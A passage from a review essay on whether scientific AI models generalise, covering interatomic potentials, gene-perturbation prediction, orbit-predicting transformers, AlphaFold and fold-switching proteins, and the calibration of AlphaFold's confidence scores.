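If softening comes from training near equilibrium, adding data from structures farther from equilibrium should reduce it. *A Foundational Potential Energy Surface Dataset for Materials* (2025) introduced such a dataset, MatPES, and reported that training potentials on it removed most of the underestimate. By late 2026 the best slopes were very close to 1. In *FACTO*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) report a slope of 0.986 on high-energy crystals for their largest model. They tested their own model, but the benchmark is public, so others can repeat the test.

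Forces can be inaccurate even when the slope is near 1, because errors in both directions can cancel. *FP-DeErr* (Amirian, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven potentials on atoms far from equilibrium, defined as those with a DFT force above 1 eV/Å. The atoms came from MatPES and from a sample of randomly displaced structures in OMat24, another large dataset. The table gives the range of average errors in the size of the force.

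| Potentials | Error on MatPES (eV/Å) | Error on OMat24 sample (eV/Å) |
|---|---|---|
| Three trained on MatPES | 0.16–0.43 | 0.51–0.70 |
| Four trained on OMat24 | 0.27–1.13 | 0.10–0.20 |

Each group of potentials did best on the dataset it was trained on, although both datasets contain many atoms far from equilibrium. The best MatPES potential had even been trained on OMat24 earlier. Differences in how the two datasets' builders ran DFT may explain some of the gap. The 1.13 is for UMA, which predicts many forces very accurately but makes a few enormous errors. A simulation computes forces millions of times, so it is likely to include such an error eventually.

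In *Understanding compression-extension error asymmetry in universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Du, Lv and colleagues (2026) squeezed and stretched thousands of crystals by up to 10 percent in each direction. All eleven potentials they tested had larger force errors on the squeezed crystals, but squeezing also produces larger true forces. In crystals from the Materials Project, the error at 10 percent was a smaller fraction of the true force under compression than under stretching, even though the squeezed crystals were less like those in three public training datasets. This advantage held up less well in a second collection, taken from experimental structures. Distance from the training data is therefore an unreliable guide to relative error here, as it was for individual drug-binding predictions.

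Potentials show other weaknesses in longer simulations. *Dyna-Mat* (Gawkowski, Artrith and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 potentials against 17 DFT simulations of moving atoms. The median force error fell from 0.166 eV/Å in the oldest group of potentials to 0.054 eV/Å in the newest. The pressure error did not fall steadily, and Gawkowski and colleagues suspect the DFT stress values in the training data are the cause. In one platinum-cobalt alloy, a potential from the newest group reproduced the atomic arrangement less accurately than any from the oldest group.

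Models can be inaccurate on new combinations of familiar parts. *Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) tested potentials on molecules built entirely from fragments in the training set. Most models performed reasonably well when the only change was a longer chain. On four other kinds of recombination, errors were often ten to a hundred times larger than on familiar molecules, and accuracy on familiar molecules did not reliably predict accuracy on the new ones.

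### Switching genes on and off

Biology has no equivalent of DFT that can compute the correct answer on demand, so every label requires an experiment. The task, as in the Virtual Cell Challenge, is to predict how the activity of all the other genes changes when a biologist turns one or two genes up or down, an intervention called a perturbation. If models could predict the effects of perturbations, laboratories could skip many experiments, including most of those on the roughly 200 million pairs of human genes.

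Several groups have built foundation models for this purpose. These large networks first train on gene activity in millions of cells, which is meant to teach them how genes relate to one another, and then train briefly on measured perturbations. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared five foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) and two other deep learning models (GEARS and CPA) with very simple methods. Because scBERT, Geneformer and UCE were not designed for this task, the researchers added a linear output layer to each.

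The first test used leukaemia cells in which an earlier study had increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 genes pairs. The models trained on the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for the other half. The researchers repeated this with five random divisions of the pairs.

The simple method for pairs is to add the two separate effects. Let $y^{\varnothing}$ be the activity of all genes in undisturbed cells, on a logarithmic scale, and $y^A$ and $y^B$ the activity after turning up gene A or gene B. The additive prediction is

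$$\hat y^{AB}=y^A+y^B-y^{\varnothing}.$$

If some gene has activity 5 in undisturbed cells, 6 after A and 4.5 after B, the prediction is 5.5 after both. The method uses no data on pairs, yet all seven deep models had substantially larger errors. The error was the distance between predicted and measured activity over the 1,000 most active genes:

$$L_2(\hat y,y)=\sqrt{\sum_g(\hat y_g-y_g)^2}.$$

Biologists study pairs largely to find interactions, where the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects. The additive method can never predict an interaction, but it loses little accuracy on average because interactions are rare. The researchers found 5,035 among 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene, or about 4 percent.

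They therefore also tested how well each deep model found interactions. None did better than a method that predicts no change. That method finds some interactions because the most common type, called buffering, is a joint effect smaller than the sum of the separate effects. The deep models also predicted mostly buffering. They rarely predicted synergy, where the joint effect is larger than the sum, and even more rarely predicted it correctly. For most measured genes, the predictions of scGPT, UCE and scBERT did not vary across perturbations.

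### Genes that nobody has perturbed in the training data

In the second test, the models had to predict the effect of turning down single genes whose perturbation was absent from the training data. The additive method cannot do this, so the researchers used a linear model. Put the training results in a table $Y$ with a row for each measured gene and a column for each perturbation. The model approximates it as

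$$Y\approx GWP^{\mathsf T}+b.$$

Here $b$ is each gene's average activity over the training perturbations, $G$ describes each measured gene by a few numbers, and $P$ does the same for each perturbed gene. The researchers computed $G$ from the main patterns of variation in $Y$ (its principal components) and took the rows of $P$ from $G$, so genes whose activity varies together get similar descriptions. With $I$ the identity matrix and $\lambda=0.1$ a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, the matrix $W$ comes from a single formula:

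$$W=(G^{\mathsf T}G+\lambda I)^{-1}G^{\mathsf T}(Y-b)P(P^{\mathsf T}P+\lambda I)^{-1}.$$

With ten numbers per gene, $W$ has only 100 entries. To predict a new perturbation, one inserts the new gene's description in $P$. An even simpler method drops the first term and always predicts the average $b$.

On three datasets, none of the deep models the researchers could test consistently beat either the linear model or the average. The researchers then used the gene descriptions that scGPT and scFoundation had learned from millions of cells as $G$ in the linear model. This worked at least as well as the full scGPT, but not consistently better than using descriptions computed from the small training table.

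The only method that consistently beat all the others was the linear model that took its descriptions of the perturbations from separate perturbation experiments. For two of the three datasets, those experiments used a different cell line. This suggests that the models had lacked the right kind of data. A large collection of data on which genes are active together in ordinary cells seems to have been a poor substitute for data on how cells respond to perturbations.

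Earlier papers had reported successes partly because they used weak baselines. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* compared GEARS on unseen genes with CPA (which was never meant for that task), a prediction of no change, and a linear model of an inferred gene network. According to Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, the linear model in scGPT's original comparison seems to have predicted no change for every unseen gene.

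Their own benchmark was also limited to four datasets, all from a few laboratory cell lines, and they capped the additional training at three days. But they asked the models' developers to review their code, and other groups have found similar results. *Systema* reports that simple averages performed comparably to CPA, GEARS and scGPT on ten datasets. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) describes a simple method that beat the leading deep models.

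### Do the metrics or the data explain the result?

Some researchers reply that good predictions cannot be identified with the usual metrics. Suppose a perturbation changes 10 of 1,000 genes by 0.5 each, and each gene's measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Predicting no change gives an $L_2$ error of about $\sqrt{12.5}\approx3.54$, and a perfect prediction gives about $\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$, which is 11 percent lower. A model that predicts all ten changes exactly but is off by 0.06 on each of the other genes has an error of about 3.68, which is higher than the error from predicting no change.

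This is a serious problem for averages over many genes, but it doesn't account for the result on pairs. For pairs, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also scored only the genes that changed most and used a correlation between predicted and measured changes. The additive method still performed best.

But a different metric can change the ranking. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, cites six benchmarks in which foundation models did not outperform linear baselines and three newer ones designed to find metrics on which they do better. It leaves the question open. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) scored predictions against individual cells instead of the average over all cells with the same perturbation. By that measure, both GEARS and the additive method had a negative $R^2$ on unseen pairs, while the deep model PerturbedVAE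 did much better. Accuracy on individual cells matters to a biologist who wants to know whether a perturbation affects all cells or only some, but it does not make the average predictions more accurate.

Another reply is that deep models need more perturbation data. This fits the success of the linear model that used perturbation data from separate experiments. *PerturbDiff* (2026) reports that a new deep model beat its competitors on nearly all metrics on two very large datasets but came second on a smaller one, as would be expected if a lack of data were holding deep models back. But the model's own developers made the comparison, and larger datasets also help simple methods.

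*OCCAM* (2026) provides the closest thing to an independent success for a deep model. It introduces a new model and compares it with four other deep models and four simple baselines. One of those deep models, TxPert, uses networks of known relations between genes. In a liver cancer cell line, TxPert's predicted changes had an average correlation of 0.34 with the measured ones, compared with 0.23 for copying the same perturbation's effects from other cell lines. This is fairly good evidence that a deep model can beat a sensible baseline, because the developers of a competing model had no reason to favour TxPert. However, the result covers one metric in one cell line, and only the combinations of cell line and perturbation were new. The models had already seen the cell line, and data on the perturbations were available from other cell lines.

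OCCAM led the other deep models in 8 of 12 comparisons (four metrics in each of three settings), but in only 5 when the simple baselines were included. It was the best of all nine methods at telling perturbations apart, including in embryonic stem cells, which its perturbation predictor had not seen in training. In those cells, the five deep models had average errors of 0.14 to 0.20 in gene activity, at least ten times the 0.014 from predicting the activity of undisturbed cells. The developers attribute these errors to a change in both cell type and measurement method. A biologist could therefore use such a model to help identify which perturbation caused a response in a new kind of cell, but not yet to predict how active each gene will be.

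## Does accurate prediction show that a model has learned the underlying rules?

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This was enough to predict the planets' positions. Newton's law of gravitation yields the same ellipses, but it also applies to tides, falling stones and planets that pull each other off course.

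On a test drawn from the training distribution, a model that has learned only the regularities of its training data can do as well as one that has learned the underlying rule. To distinguish them, researchers have to find tasks where the rule still holds but a model relying on those regularities may fail. Masters and colleagues did this for drug binding by destroying the binding sites of proteins, and found that AlphaFold 3 often still predicted the ligand in the same place.

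### From orbits to forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this on planetary motion, where the rule is known exactly. They used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each, and wrote each one as a sequence of positions. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next position. Its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen.

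In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's future depends only on its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities involved. If the network had learned to work with the state, it should also do so after a little training on a new task. Vafa and colleagues tested this with what they call an inductive bias probe. (An inductive bias is a learning method's tendency to prefer some answers when the data leave several open.) The probe has four steps:

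1. Make up a quantity that depends only on the state, here a random weighted sum of its components, and calculate it for 100 points on the simulated orbits.
2. Train a copy of the network briefly on those 100 examples.
3. Repeat with other made-up quantities until there are 100 copies.
4. Give all the copies the same new orbits and check whether orbits with similar states get similar predictions.

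The probe does not mark individual predictions as right or wrong, because 100 examples leave many reasonable ways to continue. For two inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$, it calculates

$$\hat I(x_i,x_j)=-\,\mathbb{E}_D\bigl[(\hat m_D(x_i)-\hat m_D(x_j))^2\bigr],$$

where $\hat m_D$ is the copy trained on dataset $D$. A value near zero means that the copies treat the two inputs alike. Vafa and colleagues compared these values with those of a simple model that receives the state directly. The two sets of values should match if the network also works from the state, but they matched poorly. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

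They also gave the network a task with a definite answer. Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun is

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $G$ is a constant, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The researchers trained the network on the true forces at 1 percent of the points in our own solar system and had it predict the rest. The predictions were poor. They then trained it on the size of the force in thousands of solar systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarise its predictions. On five different samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, including $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. The same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a model that had received the true state.

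The evidence is the network's poor force predictions. The strange formulas don't show that the network learned them as laws, because a search for a formula will return something even when the predictions follow no simple rule.

Missing information about the planets' masses does not explain the failure in our own solar system. A light planet's path around a heavy sun does not depend on the planet's mass, but the force on it does, so the path alone is not enough to work out the force. However, the researchers rescaled the solar system forces so that the largest in each sequence was 1, which cancels the masses. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where the motion does reveal the masses, and gave it two known values from each test orbit. The results were no better.

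In experiments with the board game Othello, Vafa and colleagues took a network trained to predict moves and trained it further to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. This suggests that such networks learn what they need to predict legal moves rather than the full state of the board.

### Kepler or Newton?

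Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit network failed largely because of how its input encoded positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by its own list of initially random numbers. Neighbouring bins therefore started with nothing in common, and the network learned only roughly which ones were close together. When Liu and colleagues tried to read the true coordinates from the trained network's representation of the bins, they got an $R^2$ of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Because the force depends on distance, a network with such an imprecise representation of distance had little chance of learning it.

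Liu and colleagues therefore trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up over a long forecast. They also varied the number of past positions that the network could use. Newton's law needs only two. For a planet at position $\vec r$ and a short time step $\Delta t$,

$$\vec r(t+\Delta t)\approx 2\vec r(t)-\vec r(t-\Delta t)-\Delta t^2\,\frac{GM\,\vec r(t)}{\lVert\vec r(t)\rVert^3},$$

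where $M$ is the mass of the sun. The last term is the effect of gravity.

The researchers then looked for the force inside each network with a linear probe, which tests whether a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers reproduces a given quantity. In the network given two past positions, the probe recovered the force almost perfectly ($R^2$ of 0.999). In the network given 100, it recovered the force less well (about 0.9) but the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (0.998). The network given two positions therefore seems to calculate roughly as Newton would, and the one given 100 to fit an ellipse as Kepler would.

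This is weaker evidence that the network learned Newtonian mechanics than it seems. Rearranging the equation above shows that the force is approximately a weighted sum of the two input positions and the predicted one. A linear probe could therefore find the force in almost any accurate network that uses just those two positions. In addition, all the simulated planets orbited a sun of the same mass, so the network could not learn how the force depends on mass.

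The ellipse-fitting network predicted better than the force-based one because it averages over many positions, so noise affects it less. This may be the most useful result, since a developer who chose by benchmark score would pick the network that should fail when a second planet pulls the orbit away from an ellipse. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to do better in such cases, but they describe this as speculation and did not test it.

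### New starting conditions under the same equation

Networks that replace numerical solvers allow a more direct test. A network that has learned an equation should still predict accurately when the starting conditions change and the equation stays the same.

In *Out-of-distribution generalization of deep-learning surrogates for 2D PDE-generated dynamics*, Nguyen and Sandfeld (2026) trained five kinds of network on simulations of processes such as diffusion, fluid flow and chemical reactions. They gave each network at most 100 training simulations per process. Each network received seven successive snapshots and predicted the change to the next one, repeating this for 100 steps.

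They also tested two of the processes with unfamiliar kinds of starting conditions. One of these processes was the Gray–Scott system, a pair of diffusion-reaction equations. The training simulations started from random disturbances, and the new tests started from lines or blobs. The best network was a U-Net, which applies the same small filters across the whole image at several scales. For values scaled to lie between −1 and 1, its root-mean-square error was 0.028 on familiar starting conditions and 0.040 and 0.043 on two unfamiliar ones. A vision transformer had an error of 67 in one unfamiliar case and 206 in the other, so its predictions had diverged.

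The vision transformer's failure is weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar conditions, however, because its average error was already about 9 on familiar ones. Two other networks, including AFNO, the architecture behind the weather model FourCastNet, also trained poorly on this system. With so few simulations, these networks may not have learned the familiar cases, let alone the equation.

The other process was the movement of dislocations, which are line-shaped defects in crystals. The U-Net was trained on crowded images in which no single defect was recognisable, but it still predicted fairly well how a few isolated loops would spread. Nguyen and Sandfeld think this strongly suggests that it had learned the underlying dynamics. That seems right for the form of the equation it was trained on. In these equations, what happens at a point depends mainly on its immediate surroundings, and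 a U-Net's small filters suit such a rule. A sparse image may also consist of patches like those in a crowded one, even if it is unfamiliar as a whole. The researchers kept the equation's parameters fixed, so the tests do not show whether the network would still predict well if, say, the reaction were faster.

In the experiments of Wei and colleagues, however, a U-Net was one of the two data-driven networks whose errors grew by orders of magnitude when a similar system started from geometric shapes. The reason is unclear because the two studies differ in many ways, including their inputs and how they treat the edges of the image. Wei and colleagues also compared 200 designs for their equation-based solver. The designs that adapted best were generally not those with the lowest training error, so training error was a poor guide to which design suited the physics.

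### Did AlphaFold 2 learn the physics of folding?

A protein generally settles into a shape with low free energy, a quantity that depends on both the forces between atoms and the atoms' random motion. If AlphaFold 2 has learned how free energy depends on shape, it should predict the shapes of proteins unlike any in its training data. It might instead have learned which shapes tend to go with which alignments of related protein sequences.

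Roney and Ovchinnikov made an early argument for learned physics in 2022. They gave AlphaFold 2 candidate structures for a protein, but no alignment, and ranked the candidates by the model's confidence. This ranking agreed with the candidates' true accuracy about as well as rankings from the best existing methods did. They concluded that the model had learned an approximate energy function. On their account, the alignment mainly helps the model find the right region among an enormous number of possible shapes, and the model uses the energy function to identify the best shape in that region.

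A second argument came from OpenFold, an open reproduction of AlphaFold 2. It is a fair stand-in for the original, since *OpenProteinSet* reports average GDT_TS scores of 73.8 for OpenFold and 74.6 for AlphaFold 2 on 90 protein domains from CASP15. Ahdritz and colleagues (2024) retrained OpenFold on restricted data. Most proteins contain helices, in which the chain coils, and sheets, in which stretches of chain lie side by side. The network generalised surprisingly well even when the researchers removed nearly all examples of one or the other from training. It also needed far fewer examples than expected, doing nearly as well with 10,000 training structures as with more than 100,000.

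This makes it hard to argue that the network only looks up whole folds. But it still received an alignment for each test protein, and it may have learned a general method of turning alignments into shapes. Such a method would work on new folds without any knowledge of energy. *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design* describes another finding from the team, that separate training runs pass through similar stages. The predicted structures are at first roughly one-dimensional, then flat and finally three-dimensional. This shows that the network learns geometry in an orderly way, but not whether energy plays any part.

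### Proteins with two folds

Fold-switching proteins provide a harder test. Each has a single sequence but takes two quite different shapes. If two shapes have free energies $G_1$ and $G_2$, the ratio of the time the protein spends in them is

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2}=e^{-(G_1-G_2)/k_BT},$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ the temperature. At room temperature, a difference of one kilocalorie per mole, less than the energy of a typical hydrogen bond, gives a ratio of about five to one. When both shapes are common, their free energies must therefore be close, and a model with an accurate energy function should find both.

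*AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues, 2024) tested predictions for 92 proteins that switch between two shapes. Both shapes of each protein were probably in AlphaFold 2's training data, and most were probably in AlphaFold 3's. A method succeeded if it produced both shapes accurately.

| Method | Proteins with both shapes predicted, out of 92 |
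|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, standard settings | 11 |
| AlphaFold 2, version for complexes | 12 |
| AlphaFold 3 | 7 |
| AlphaFold 2 with parts of the alignment masked | 7 |
| AlphaFold 2 with the alignment divided into clusters | 18 |
| All methods together | 32 |

Reaching that total took more than 280,000 predicted structures. For 56 of the proteins, earlier work had found evidence of both shapes in the alignment, but AlphaFold 2 missed one or both in 35 of them, so a lack of information in the alignments does not explain all the failures.

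The study also bears on Roney and Ovchinnikov's argument, which treats the model's confidence as a measure of energy. When one of a protein's two shapes was known to have lower energy, AlphaFold 2 predicted that shape more accurately and more confidently only half the time, no better than chance. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier result, because a rough idea of energy is enough to tell a badly folded candidate from a good one, but telling two real folds apart may require accuracy to within about a kilocalorie.

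Chakravarty and colleagues then tried seven fold switchers that were not in the training data. In about 280,000 more attempts, the models predicted the second shape of only one. The researchers conclude that some of AlphaFold's earlier successes came from memorised structures.

The drop from 32 in 92 to 1 in 7 is weak evidence for this by itself. If the true success rate were still 35 percent, the chance of at most one success in seven independent cases would be about 24 percent.

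A later experiment changed the training data instead. Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold-switched conformations*, tested eight fold-switching proteins with CFold, a version of the AlphaFold 2 network that other researchers had trained without most alternative shapes. CFold's training data included the main shape of all eight proteins but the second shape of only one. AlphaFold 2 itself predicts both shapes of seven of the eight.

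Given full alignments, CFold produced every shape from its training data and none of the seven withheld shapes. The researchers then thinned the alignments in several ways and generated 1,300 to 4,300 structures per protein, but CFold predicted only one withheld shape both accurately and confidently. That prediction would have failed the stricter accuracy threshold that CFold's developers used. For the bacterial protein RfaH, part of which switches between helices and a sheet, AlphaFold 2 confidently predicts the helical form from the full alignment, whereas CFold, which had not trained on that form, predicted the sheet.

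AlphaFold 2 and CFold have the same design, so the difference in their predictions probably comes from their training data. AlphaFold 2 may reproduce the second shapes from training, or its larger training set may have taught it more general principles. Schafer and Porter favour the first explanation, citing Ahdritz and colleagues' finding that 10,000 structures are nearly enough for training. CFold had more than 50,000. But that finding concerns accuracy on ordinary proteins, and second shapes may need more data. Schafer and Porter acknowledge that the best test would be to retrain AlphaFold 2 on everything except these second shapes, which would be very expensive.

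CFold also made the opposite mistake, predicting two folds for proteins that are closely related to an engineered fold switcher but are not known to switch themselves. These included GA98 and GB98, which differ in a single amino acid and have different folds. A model with an accurate energy function should distinguish the two folds from that one difference.

Smaller changes of shape are easier to predict. According to the review *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, CFold correctly predicted 57 percent of alternative shapes across a wider range of proteins, mostly where part of the protein had shifted or turned but kept its fold. The training data contained none of these alternatives, so CFold could not have memorised them. The review also reports that EigenFold, which has a different design, does well on local changes and poorly on fold switchers.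 CFold can therefore go somewhat beyond the shapes it has seen, but there is little evidence so far that it can work out a second fold from the energy of the atoms.

### Predicting structures without the databases

*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose AI agents, which write and run their own programs, on the same problem. Twelve agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic predicted the structures of CASP16 targets within a time limit and without a specialised neural network such as AlphaFold. The best agent's average GDT_TS was 56.9 with access to databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 without. With the databases, agents nearly matched AlphaFold 3 on targets with a close template, but their average was less than half of AlphaFold 3's on targets with no template.

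The agents' success thus depended heavily on finding a relative to copy. Being able to describe the rules of folding is also different from being able to calculate with them. The agents could use standard energy calculations, including those in the program Rosetta, but these were barely better than guessing at picking the better of two attempts by the same agent. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people have "totally underestimated" the agents. The score with databases gives some support for that, since programming a structure predictor in a limited time is hard. The score without databases is not evidence of learned physics, nor is it direct evidence about AlphaFold 3. AlphaFold 3's much better results on targets without templates must come from something other than copying a template, such as better use of the alignment.

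Designed proteins are another possible test, because their sequences can be unlike any natural one. The developers of ESMFold2, a newer structure-prediction model, claim support from laboratory tests of proteins designed with it. A design that folds as predicted is good evidence that the model works on that sequence. But designers usually select the sequences for which a model's confidence is highest, so even a high success rate would not show that the model has learned a rule that holds for proteins in general.

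### Looking inside protein language models

Researchers can also examine how a network arrives at its predictions. Protein language models are convenient for this because they learn from sequences alone, by predicting amino acids that have been hidden. The widely studied ESM-2 receives no structures or alignments, yet researchers can read from it which amino acids touch in the folded protein.

A protein language model that predicts which amino acids touch in the folded protein might have inferred these contacts from the chemistry of the amino acids, or it might have stored the same statistics that an alignment of related sequences contains. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, tested which by changing each amino acid in a sequence to every other kind and recording how the model's predictions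 changed at all the other positions. If changing position 10 strongly affects the prediction at position 60, the model treats the two as linked. The resulting map of links resembled the one that much simpler statistical methods extract from an alignment.

They then hid most of the sequence to see how much of it the model needed. The model could often recover a contact between two distant parts of the chain from just a short stretch around each part. This suggests that the model recognises pairs of familiar fragments that tend to occur together and touch. A calculation of folding physics would need the rest of the protein, because the rest affects whether the two fragments can meet.

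This explanation fits the failure that prompted the work. Structure predictors based on language models predicted physically implausible shapes for some of the shortened proteins that cells sometimes make. If the model links two fragments because they touch in the full-length protein, it may still link them when the piece that held them together is missing.

This explanation of how ESM-2 predicts contacts may not apply to every protein model, but it shows how a network can contain accurate structural information without having learned why proteins fold. A linear probe alone would not have revealed the difference, because it shows only whether a network contains information, not how the network uses it or where it came from.

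### The no-miracles argument

Philosophers have debated a similar question about scientific theories. The no-miracles argument, usually traced to Hilary Putnam, holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, adapt it to learned models. A network contains no written theory that could be true or false, so they replace truth with accurate representation. A map can represent a river accurately without containing any sentences, and they argue that a network's internal numbers can do the same.

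Let $S$ mean that a system predicts successfully, $A$ that it accurately represents what its task is about, and $F$ that a certain share of such systems are successful. The argument is then:

- $P(S\mid A,F)$ is high: an accurate system will probably succeed.
- $P(S\mid \neg A,F)$ is low: an inaccurate one probably will not.
- Therefore $P(A\mid S,F)$ is high: a successful system is probably accurate.

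The share of successful systems is there to avoid a well-known fallacy. If accurate systems are extremely rare, most successful ones may be lucky inaccurate ones, even when both premises are true. Rowbottom and colleagues follow earlier work in estimating how common accurate systems are from how common success is:

$$P(A\mid F)=\frac{P(S\mid F)-P(S\mid\neg A,F)}{P(S\mid A,F)-P(S\mid\neg A,F)}.$$

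Suppose accurate systems succeed 90 percent of the time, inaccurate ones 10 percent, and all systems together 30 percent. Then the proportion of systems that are accurate is $(0.3-0.1)/(0.9-0.1)=0.25$, and the probability that a successful system is accurate is $0.9\times0.25/0.3=0.75$. The inference from success to accuracy can therefore work even if most systems fail.

But the result is sensitive to that overall share. If only 14 percent of systems succeed, the same calculation gives 0.32. Nobody knows the share for scientific AI, because developers try many networks they never publish, and published successes may be due to leakage or weak baselines.

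The second premise also depends on what counts as success. A system that copies the nearest known answer can do very well on cases similar to the training data. If such copying raises the success rate of inaccurate systems from 10 to 60 percent, and a quarter of all systems are still accurate, the probability that a successful system is accurate falls from 75 to 33 percent.

Rowbottom and colleagues restrict the argument to systems with many successful novel predictions, and their main example is AlphaFold 2. In CASP14, its median error for the protein backbone was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the runner-up. Simple copying cannot explain that gap, since the other groups could use the same public structures. Rowbottom and colleagues also write that AlphaFold 2 does not merely memorise structures. The fold-switching studies suggest that this is true of its ordinary predictions but not of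 some of its predictions of a protein's second shape, so the premise may hold for only some of the model's predictions.

The orbit experiments raise a different question about what the system is supposed to represent. The transformer's success may well show that it represents the planets' positions accurately. But if it is supposed to represent the law of gravitation, it is a counterexample to the second premise, because it predicted orbits almost perfectly but could not be adapted to predict forces. Rowbottom and colleagues define accuracy relative to the task, so their conclusion covers only the representation of positions, and a network that fits ellipses would fully satisfy it.

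Rowbottom and colleagues discuss Urbain Le Verrier's 1846 prediction of the existence of Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Le Verrier relied on Newton's laws, but also on the Titius–Bode law, a numerical pattern in the planets' distances from the Sun that is far from true in general. They conclude that success supports the accuracy of the predictive machinery as a whole, but not of each part. The parts of a learned model are much harder to identify, so it is difficult to say which of its regularities would hold for a new kind of case.

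Rowbottom and colleagues claim only that either both versions of the argument are sound or neither is. Someone who doubts that AlphaFold 2's success shows it has accurate internal representations could therefore take their paper as a reason to also doubt the original argument about scientific theories.

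## Does a model's stated confidence reveal when it is wrong?

AlphaFold attaches confidence scores to every structure it predicts. If low scores reliably marked the bad predictions, biologists could safely use the rest, even if the model had learned no physics and the protein was unlike anything in the training data.

### How AlphaFold produces its scores

The score for each amino acid, pLDDT (predicted local distance difference test), runs from 0 to 100. It estimates how well the prediction reproduces the distances from that amino acid to its neighbours within 15 Å. For an amino acid with 20 neighbours, the prediction might get 10 of the distances right to within 0.5 Å, 14 to within 1 Å, 18 to within 2 Å and all 20 to within 4 Å. The true score would then be the average of the four percentages, $(50+70+90+100)/4=77.5$.

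AlphaFold's developers could calculate true accuracy scores during training because they had the measured structures. A small additional part of the network learned to predict these scores from the internal numbers the network uses to build the structure. The true score can't be calculated for a protein whose structure has not been measured, so pLDDT is this part's estimate of it.

A predicted protein structure can have high pLDDT throughout and still have the wrong overall shape, for example if two accurately predicted domains sit at the wrong angle to each other. The predicted aligned error (PAE) is meant to detect this. $\mathrm{PAE}_{ij}$ is the expected error, in ångströms, in the position of amino acid $j$ when the predicted and true structures are aligned at amino acid $i$. In the example, PAE should be low within each domain and high between them.

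For complexes, AlphaFold summarises the errors between chains in a score called ipTM, the interface predicted TM-score. *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, from Arne Elofsson's group at Stockholm University (Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson, 2026), gives it as

$$\mathrm{ipTM}=\max_i\frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{j\in D_i}\frac{1}{1+(\mathrm{PAE}_{ij}/d_0)^2},$$

where $D_i$ contains the amino acids in all the other chains. The distance $d_0$ grows with the number of amino acids $N$, usually as $1.24\sqrt[3]{N-15}-1.8$. The score runs from 0 to 1.

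Because ipTM averages over whole chains, it can be low even when the predicted contact is good. Suppose one chain has 100 amino acids in a domain that binds, with a PAE of 3 Å, and 100 in a floppy tail, with a PAE of 30 Å. The ipTM is about 0.39. Cutting off the tail raises it to about 0.60 if the PAE in the domain stays the same. *Rēs ipSAE loquunt* reports that many users have seen such increases without any change in the predicted interaction, and it proposes a replacement score, ipSAE, that counts only pairs of amino acids with a low PAE.

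All these scores are learned predictions of the model's own error, so they can fail under the same distribution shift as the predicted structure. The training data include some proteins with few relatives, so the network could learn that an input alignment with few sequences often goes with a large error. But a mutation that changes a protein's fold may leave the alignment almost unchanged, giving the network little basis for a lower score.

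### Calibration on familiar and novel cases

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Among all predictions with a stated confidence of $p$, the share that are correct should be $p$:

$$\Pr(\text{correct}\mid\text{confidence}=p)=p.$$

Suppose a model makes ten predictions on familiar proteins and ten on novel ones, all with 90 percent confidence. Nine of the familiar predictions are right, but only five of the novel ones are. The model looks calibrated on the familiar proteins and overconfident on the novel ones. The novel result is unlikely to be bad luck, because a model that was right 90 percent of the time would get five or fewer out of ten only about once in 600 attempts. The familiar result is only weak evidence of calibration, because a model that was right 70 percent of the time would get at least nine out of ten about 15 percent of the time.

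An average over many cases can hide a model's overconfidence on novel ones. Suppose a model states 90 percent confidence in every prediction, but is right on 90 percent of familiar cases and only 50 percent of novel ones. If 90 percent of the test set is familiar, the model will be right $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.5=86$ percent of the time. Its confidence is then only 4 points too high overall, although it is 40 points too high on the novel cases.

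A confidence score can also rank predictions well without being calibrated. If a model's confidence is 99 percent for every correct prediction and 95 percent for every wrong one, the ranking is perfect, but the 95 percent is misleading because none of those predictions are correct.

### What CASP has found

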